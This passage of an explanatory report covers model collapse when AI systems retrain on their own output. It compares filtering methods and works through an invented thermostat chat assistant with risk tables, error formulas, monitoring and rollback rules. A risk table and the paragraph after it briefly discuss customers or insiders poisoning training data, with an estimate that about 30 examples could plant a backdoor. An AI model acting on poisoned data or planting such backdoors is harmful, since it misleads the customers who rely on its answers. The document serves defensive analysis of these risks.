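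The test scores support this conclusion less strongly than the proof does. Self-review gave the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models, but on MBPP+, Code Llama did best with no review, scoring 21.4 percent compared with 9.0 percent for the compile check. Self-review also rejected three-quarters of the candidates, while the compile check rejected only code that didn't compile, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of who judges from the effect of how strictly they judge. Every model ended well below its starting point under all the policies, as one would expect without new real data.

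Song and colleagues also work out when an AI reviewer can replace an outside one. Let ε be the largest difference between the two reviewers' probabilities of accepting any program, and let *z* be the smallest share of the model's programs that the outside reviewer would accept for any task. If ε is smaller than *z*, the two reviewers' selections differ in at most a share ε/*z* of their content. For example, if ε is 2 percent and *z* is 50 percent, the selections differ by at most 4 percent. If the model worsens and *z* falls to 5 percent, that limit rises to 40 percent. The condition is hard to meet, because a single type of program that the AI always approves and a person always rejects makes ε equal to 1.

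### Ignoring what the model finds easy

Researchers disagree about whether a model's confidence in a text is a reason to train on it. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* mentions a 2025 proof that filtering generated data by the model's own confidence prevents collapse. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues instead recommend ignoring the words the model is most confident about. They found that a model is more confident about text it has generated than about text it hasn't seen, so high confidence is a sign that the model generated the text.

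In standard training, a model that gives the correct next word a probability *p* receives a penalty of −ln *p*, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Truncated cross-entropy sets this penalty to zero if *p* is above a threshold, which was 0.9 in the main experiments. For example, if the text continues *Guten* with *Tag* and the model gave *Tag* a probability of 0.97, that word has no effect on the parameters, whereas *Moin* with a probability of 0.02 would still receive the full penalty of 3.9.

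The bell curve shows how this could preserve variety. Suppose a preference for typical output multiplies the variance by 0.9 in each generation. If the next model ignores the most typical 10 percent of the values, the variance of the rest is 1.11 times as large, and the two effects cancel out:

0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1

If the model ignores the middle 20 percent, the variance instead grows by 12 percent per generation and more than triples in ten generations. The method depends on choosing the threshold well. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues saw the same problem in their simulations.

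They tested the method on Llama and Gemma models with about a billion parameters, over six stages. At each stage, the newest model rewrote the whole previous dataset, and the researchers added a fixed amount of new human text, so the share of human text fell from 100 percent to about a sixth. They report that the method lets a model tolerate 2.3 times as much generated data before collapsing.

This figure comes only from testing how well one Llama model recognized facts from the first part of its training data, which the models had rewritten at every stage. The researchers counted a score below 75 percent as failure, and the new method delayed failure by a factor of 2.3, although they give the factor as 1.7 in their conclusion.

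The broader tests are even less encouraging. After five rounds of rewriting, average scores were between 0.8 and 2.6 percentage points higher with the new method. But scores were also higher before any generated data entered the training set. On Wikipedia text, these are the averages for the two models:

| Model and method | Real data only | After five rounds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, standard | 65.9% | 59.4% | 6.5 points |
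| Llama, truncated | 67.8% | 61.1% | 6.7 points |
| Gemma, standard | 67.6% | 60.6% | 7.0 points |
| Gemma, truncated | 68.9% | 61.5% | 7.4 points |

The new method made the models slightly better throughout, but it didn't reduce the decline. On a second dataset, which also included mathematics and common-sense reasoning, the Llama model declined a little less with it. The method could still be useful for training, but most of these results don't show that it protects against generated data in particular. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* found that a related method leaves a self-trained model underconfident, and that adjusting a single setting largely corrects this. Such methods may change a model's confidence more than its knowledge.

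The method has since appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*, according to Parker's *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (2026). Parker repeats the factor of 2.3 as the proportion of generated data a model can tolerate, but the experiment measured how long one model's knowledge lasted.

### A filter that already knows the answer

Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, train a separate small network to choose which generated examples to train on. They describe repeated training as a random walk in which each generation's estimates move away from the truth. Their filter must reduce the squared error by a minimum proportion in every round. If it removes at least 20 percent each time, the squared error is roughly halved after three rounds, ignoring new random errors. They prove that such a filter prevents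 lasting drift without the rapidly growing amounts of generated data that earlier theory required.

Han and colleagues experimented only with simulated bell curves, in up to 25 dimensions. To train the filter, they labelled the 70 percent of points closest to the true average as good and the rest as bad, but a developer who knew the true average wouldn't need the filter. They acknowledge that the method needs a high-quality reference and that the developer must know the type of distribution in advance.

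Their main measure was the distance between the estimated and true parameters, and their description of the training data mentions updating only the average. A filter can correct the average and still cut off the tails. If it kept the 70 percent of points closest to the centre of a one-dimensional bell curve, those points would have about 31 percent of the original variance. For the translation service, such a filter would favour typical sentences, which is unhelpful if the aim is to keep *Moin*.

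### The measures compared

| Measure | What it needs | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Model owners who add it and let others test for it | Long, lightly edited text from their models | Other models, older text and thorough rephrasing |
| Provenance record | Someone who records the origin and keeps the record attached | Accidental reuse of logs and deliberately generated data | Text copied without its record, and false or incomplete records |
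| Dated snapshot | An archive with reliable collection dates | Output of all later models | Older machine output; it also lacks everything new |
| Detector | Enough text to judge, and error rates for each kind of text | Most unedited generated text | Some edited or imitative text; it also discards human text |
| External verifier | A check that doesn't depend on the generating model | Errors that the check covers | Other errors, hidden preferences and the loss of variety |
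| Model judging itself | Only the model | Some bad output, mainly in early rounds | Errors that the model has come to consider normal |
| Truncated cross-entropy | A changed training method and a suitable threshold | Too much learning from predictable words | Uncommon errors, and phrases missing from the data |
| Learned filter (Han and colleagues) | A reliable reference and a known type of distribution | Drift of the average in simulations | Possibly the tails; nobody seems to have tested it on text |

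Combining two measures helps less than their separate error rates suggest. A watermark test that misses 15 percent of marked documents and a detector that misses 10 percent would together miss 1.5 percent if their mistakes were unrelated, but a heavily rewritten page is likely to escape both. A dated snapshot combines better with a detector, because the snapshot's mistakes don't depend on the text's wording.

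Because every filter misses some generated data, a developer also has reason to monitor the trained models. Xie and Hu list several signs of collapse that are easy to track: the most common words become more probable, the number of different word sequences falls, and performance on rare names and topics gets worse early. A translation service could count how often each new model writes *Moin* when it translates the same thousand greetings. If the count fell, the developer would know that something had gone wrong, but not which documents had caused it.

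## How would a team analyse a system that retrains on its own output?

A team would diagram the whole system, trace every path from the model's answers back to its training data, and rank what could go wrong along each path. The following example and its figures are invented. A company sells smart thermostats and runs a chat assistant that answers customers' questions. Every month, the company fine-tunes the assistant on the previous month's conversations and on its help pages, some of which the assistant drafted.

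About one question in 200 concerns the Series 2, an old thermostat. Holding the button down for ten seconds erases the heating schedule on a Series 2 but only restarts newer models. An assistant that loses this distinction will give Series 2 owners harmful advice.

### Five paths back into training

McGraw and colleagues expected the first step, mapping a system onto their nine components, to be straightforward. Here the raw data is the chats and help pages. During dataset assembly, a script keeps the conversations customers rated helpful and pairs each question with its answer. The datasets are 10,000 training pairs and a test set. The learning algorithm fine-tunes the same open base model each month, and evaluation scores the result. The inputs are a customer's question and any help pages the software looks up for it. The model runs inside a chat service, which is the inference algorithm.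 Its outputs are answers to customers, suggested replies for human support agents, and drafts of help pages.

The team then follows each output as far as it can, much as Shostack suggested when he reviewed BIML's list. It finds five ways back:

1. The assistant answers a customer, the customer rates the answer helpful, and the script puts it in the next training set.
2. The assistant drafts a help page, an editor publishes it, and the page goes into the next training set.
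3. An agent pastes a suggested reply into a chat, and the log records it as human writing.
4. The software looks up a page that the assistant drafted, and the assistant repeats its contents to a customer. A mistake can spread this way within hours, before any retraining, and then enter the log.
5. A customer posts an answer on a forum, and a member of staff copies it into a help page.

*SIGMA* (2026) points out that, in practice, generated data also comes from systems that look up documents. The experiments with a single line of models therefore resemble the first path more than the others.

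Starting from the same base model each month doesn't remove last month's mistakes, because the training data carries them into the new model. This is true even though the restart may look like the periodic reset that BIML recommends for online systems.

### Seven risks in order

The team ranks each risk by how often it is likely to occur, how much harm it could do and how long it could go unnoticed.

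| Risk and BIML entry | Owner | Control | Test | How the control can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pasted replies count as human writing (`raw:2:trustworthiness`) | Head of support | Chat software tags pasted text | Compare 200 "human" replies with the suggestions on screen at the time | Agents retype a suggestion |
| 2. Logged answers return as training data (`raw:8:looping`) | Data engineer | A cap on the share of model-written pairs | Recount the share before each training run | Wrong tags make the share look smaller |
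| 3. The test set comes from the logs (`eval:2:bad eval data`) | Evaluation lead | Product specialists write a separate test set | Search the training data for test questions | The questions become outdated |
| 4. Drafted pages spread mistakes (`output:7:looped output`, `input:4:looped input`) | Help page editor | A specialist checks each draft against the manual | Slip in ten drafts with known mistakes | The manual is wrong, or the specialist skims |
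| 5. Customers plant false answers (`data:1:poisoning`) | Security engineer | A limit on training pairs per account | Try to plant a harmless falsehood in a copy of the system | An attacker opens many accounts |
| 6. The rating filter drops rare questions (`raw:5:encoding integrity`) | Data engineer | A minimum number of Series 2 pairs | Count them, and check that their answers are right | The script repeats a few old pairs |
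| 7. An employee alters the data (`system:8:insider`) | Security engineer | Two people approve every change | Attempt an unapproved change | The second person can't recognise poison |

The team ranks pasted replies first because they happen every day and because the cap on model-written pairs depends on correct tags. It ranks the test set above the help pages because scoring a model against last month's answers would hide the other problems, much as it did for Wyllie and colleagues' classifiers.

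The team ranks poisoning fifth, even though Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning formula suggests that about 30 examples could plant a simple backdoor. But the training script trains the model to imitate the assistant's side of each chat, so an attacker would first have to get the assistant to say the false answer, as Tay's users did, and then rate it helpful. The company also knows of nobody with much reason to try, though a maker of insulin pumps might rank this risk first.

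### How far the errors build up

A simple model shows why the share of generated data matters so much. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a real assistant. Let e(t) be the share of wrong answers in the training data in month *t*. Fresh data from people has an error rate of e₀, and a share *s* of the training data is model output. The model repeats the errors it learned and adds a further *d*. Then

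e(t+1) = (1 − s) × e₀ + s × (e(t) + d)

This is the earlier formula for recursive pollution with *s* in place of *g*. If *s* is below 1, the error rate settles at

e₀ + s × d / (1 − s)

The table shows how many percentage points the loop adds to the training data's error rate if *d* is 2 points and the first training set is entirely human-generated.

| Share of model output | After 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months | Eventually |
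|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 8.4 | 12.9 | 18 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 | No limit in the formula |

According to the company's tags, 7,000 of its 10,000 training pairs are model output, so *s* is 0.7. The head of support then discovers that agents pasted model output into two-thirds of the other 3,000, so *s* is really 0.9. The eventual damage is almost four times what the team calculated.

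Customers see a higher error rate than the training data has, because the newest model adds its own *d*. Their answers settle at e₀ + d/(1 − s), which is 4 points above the fresh data when *s* is 0.5 and 20 points above it when *s* is 0.9. *Data Feedback Loops* proves an upper limit of the same form for bias. If each round brings *m* human examples and *k* model-made ones, and a model's output is at most δ more biased than its training data, the total increase is at most

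δ × (m + k) / m

In that proof, all the old data stays in the training set. Keeping old conversations would therefore slow the company's problem, but wouldn't necessarily lower the level it eventually reaches.

The company partly controls *d*. In the same paper's experiments with language models, toxicity and repetition grew much less when the model sampled its words than when it used beam search. Sampling might not help with factual mistakes, though.

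Xie and Hu suggest that generated data should make up 30 to 50 percent of the training data for models that follow instructions, and at most 10 percent for medical, legal or financial reasoning. In the illustrative model, a cap of 50 percent limits the added error to 2 points, and a cap of 10 percent to about 0.2. These are rules of thumb, because the safe share depends on *d*, which the company has to measure.

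The model also leaves out changes in the variety of questions. If Series 2 owners get bad advice and stop using the chat, the wrong answers they were getting disappear from the logs and the measured error rate falls. *Data Feedback Loops* likewise assumes that the trained model doesn't change which questions people ask. That assumption is reasonable for holiday photos, but less so for customers who come back because the first answer didn't work.

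### What a verifier changes

Suppose the company uses a verifier to check the assistant's answers before training on them, and the verifier keeps 90 percent of the correct answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Fresh data has an error rate of 3 percent, and the team adds enough checked answers to keep *s* at 0.9. The error rate of the training data settles at about 1.3 percent, compared with 21 percent without the verifier. This is below the rate for fresh data because the verifier also removes mistakes that the assistant learned from people.

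This assumes that the verifier catches every kind of mistake equally well. Suppose instead that it accepts a quarter of the new mistakes, or 0.5 points a month, as readily as correct answers. Those mistakes alone eventually add at least

0.9 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 4.5 points

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies such a bias in linear regression. The verifier has a rough estimate of the right answer and accepts any example close enough to that estimate. Filtering helps at first because it removes random error. After many rounds of retraining, however, the model ends up at the verifier's estimate, whether or not it is right. A stricter verifier changes how quickly this happens but not where the model ends up.

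The early gains can be large. Yi and colleagues trained an image model on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own filtered output. Its digits eventually looked about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real ones. But their theory assumes that no fresh data is added after the start. The thermostat company adds about 1,000 human pairs a month, which would presumably keep the assistant from adopting all of the verifier's mistakes. But if the verifier and the human agents both rely on a manual that gives the wrong Series 2 instructions, the fresh pairs won't correct that error.

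### What to measure each month

Product specialists write 1,000 test questions with correct answers, and nobody may train on them. The first assistant, trained only on human writing, gets 5 percent wrong. The company decides to reject any later model that gets 7 percent or more wrong. If mistakes on different questions are independent, an unchanged model would fail by chance in fewer than one month in 100.

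With *s* at 0.9 and *d* at 2 points, the first retrained model gets 6.8 percent wrong and the second 8.4 percent, so the company would probably reject the second. If it compared each model only with the previous month's and allowed a rise of up to 2 points, it might never reject one. The expected rises would be 1.8 points, then 1.6, then 1.5, all within the limit, but the error rate would still climb to 23 percent.

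The company therefore keeps the first assistant as a frozen reference. Each month, specialists mark both models' answers to a sample of new customer questions. If both do worse than before, the questions have probably changed, perhaps because a new thermostat has come out. If only the current model does worse, retraining is the more likely cause. The reference gets less useful with age because its training data doesn't cover new products, and the comparison can't reveal a mistake that both models make.

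Rare cases need their own test, because a random set of 1,000 questions would include only about five on the Series 2. The specialists write 200 more and score them separately.

A model's score can also improve while its predictions become less varied. Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, repeatedly retrained GPT-2 on its own text. By the second generation, its perplexity had improved from 30.9 to 23.0, but its entropy on a fixed set of prompts had fallen from 3.48 to 2.64. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its predictions over possible next words. By the tenth generation, perplexity had worsened to 208.

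Zhang treats a fall in entropy to half its original value as an early warning. In five runs with a smaller model, the warning came a median of two generations before visible collapse, but he counted collapse as visible only when perplexity stayed above five times its best value. In the GPT-2 run, entropy fell below half in the fourth generation, when perplexity had already risen to 50.1. A rule to stop when perplexity was worse than at the start would have worked just as early. In another run, which included 10 percent real data, the warning would have been a false alarm, because entropy fell below half in the second generation but perplexity never went above 34 and later recovered.

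Scoring how well an answer reads is a poor substitute for checking whether it is right. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models' accuracy fell during long conversations while their replies stayed coherent and became more alike. None of the warning signals tested met the researchers' criteria. The study examined long conversations rather than retraining, but a monthly fluency check could similarly miss a failing assistant.

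There is also little evidence on where to set alarm thresholds. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) compares warning methods at equal false-alarm rates, so a method can't appear to warn earlier just by raising more alarms. For language models, though, it only checks whether three signals moved in the expected direction, using values read off Shumailov and colleagues' published graphs. The thermostat company has to choose its own thresholds and find out how often they give false alarms.

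### Predicting the loss of rare cases

A test set can show that the Series 2 answers have got worse, but the company would rather know beforehand. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues (the team that ran the clothing experiment, not the one that wrote *Silent Collapse*) published a method for forecasting such losses over six rounds of training, based mainly on results from single rounds.

In most of the researchers' experiments, a sequence fails if the share of typical examples of a rare group ends up below half its original level. They first run a few short sequences to see what kinds of models result. They then train many separate models for one round each, on datasets with different numbers of rare examples, and record how often each model produces such examples.

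Probability theory supplies the rest. Suppose a training set has 40 fresh examples, of which 5 percent are rare on average, and 88 from a model that produces rare ones 2 percent of the time. The chance that the set contains no rare examples at all is

0.95^40 × 0.98^88 ≈ 0.02

By calculating the chance of every possible count and repeating this over six rounds, the researchers estimate how likely the sequence is to fail.

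They tested the method on ten kinds of generative model that learned simple patterns of points. For nine of them, the predicted chance of failure was off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, a standard version of the diffusion method DDIM, it was off by 16.4 points, because the output kept drifting in later rounds in a way that didn't show up in the single rounds. On pictures of T-shirts and bags, the method's average error was about 4 points after 5,694 training runs, while estimates based on complete sequences were still off by 6.4 points after 18,816 runs.

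The systems tested were very different from a support assistant. Each training set had 128 examples, and none of the experiments used a large language model. The forecasts also depend on the exact conditions. When the researchers disturbed the generated pictures but based their forecast on measurements from undisturbed ones, they predicted a failure rate of 8.8 percent, and the actual rate was 35.4 percent.

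A more accurate forecast might not change a decision either. In four tests with pictures, a crude forecast that assumed each model copied the proportions in its training data was off by 10.8 points on average, compared with 3.1 for the new method. But both forecasts were on the same side of the researchers' 20 percent risk limit in every test, so a team that cared only about the limit would have made the same choices with either.

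The thermostat company can't afford thousands of training runs, but it could train next month's assistant five times on different random samples and compare the Series 2 scores. If the scores varied widely, the company would know that the Series 2 answers depended on a few examples. It should count correct reset instructions rather than answers that mention the Series 2, since the assistant could keep naming the old thermostat while giving the new one's instructions.

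### Rolling back

The company writes its rollback rule in advance. If a model fails either test, the last one that passed stays in service. The same happens if the specialists haven't finished marking, which follows "Fail Securely", a principle McGraw and colleagues took from older security engineering. Xie and Hu also recommend a fixed plan that includes reducing the share of generated data, adding real data and returning to the last stable version.

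Repairing a model later can take more real data and more training. In one of Zhang's *Silent Collapse* runs, brief retraining with 0.5 percent real data lowered perplexity to 64 in the second-generation model but only to 124 in the eighth. With 10 percent real data and four times as much training, every version tested ended up between 37 and 41. A company that has kept enough real data can therefore still recover late, at least with a model as small as the one tested.

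After restoring the old model, the company also has to remove the suspect pairs from the rejected model's training data, or next month's model will learn from them again. If a faulty model was in service before anyone noticed the fault, the help pages it drafted are still online, and the restored assistant will look them up and repeat them. An editor has to withdraw those pages, and can find them all only if somebody recorded which model drafted each one.
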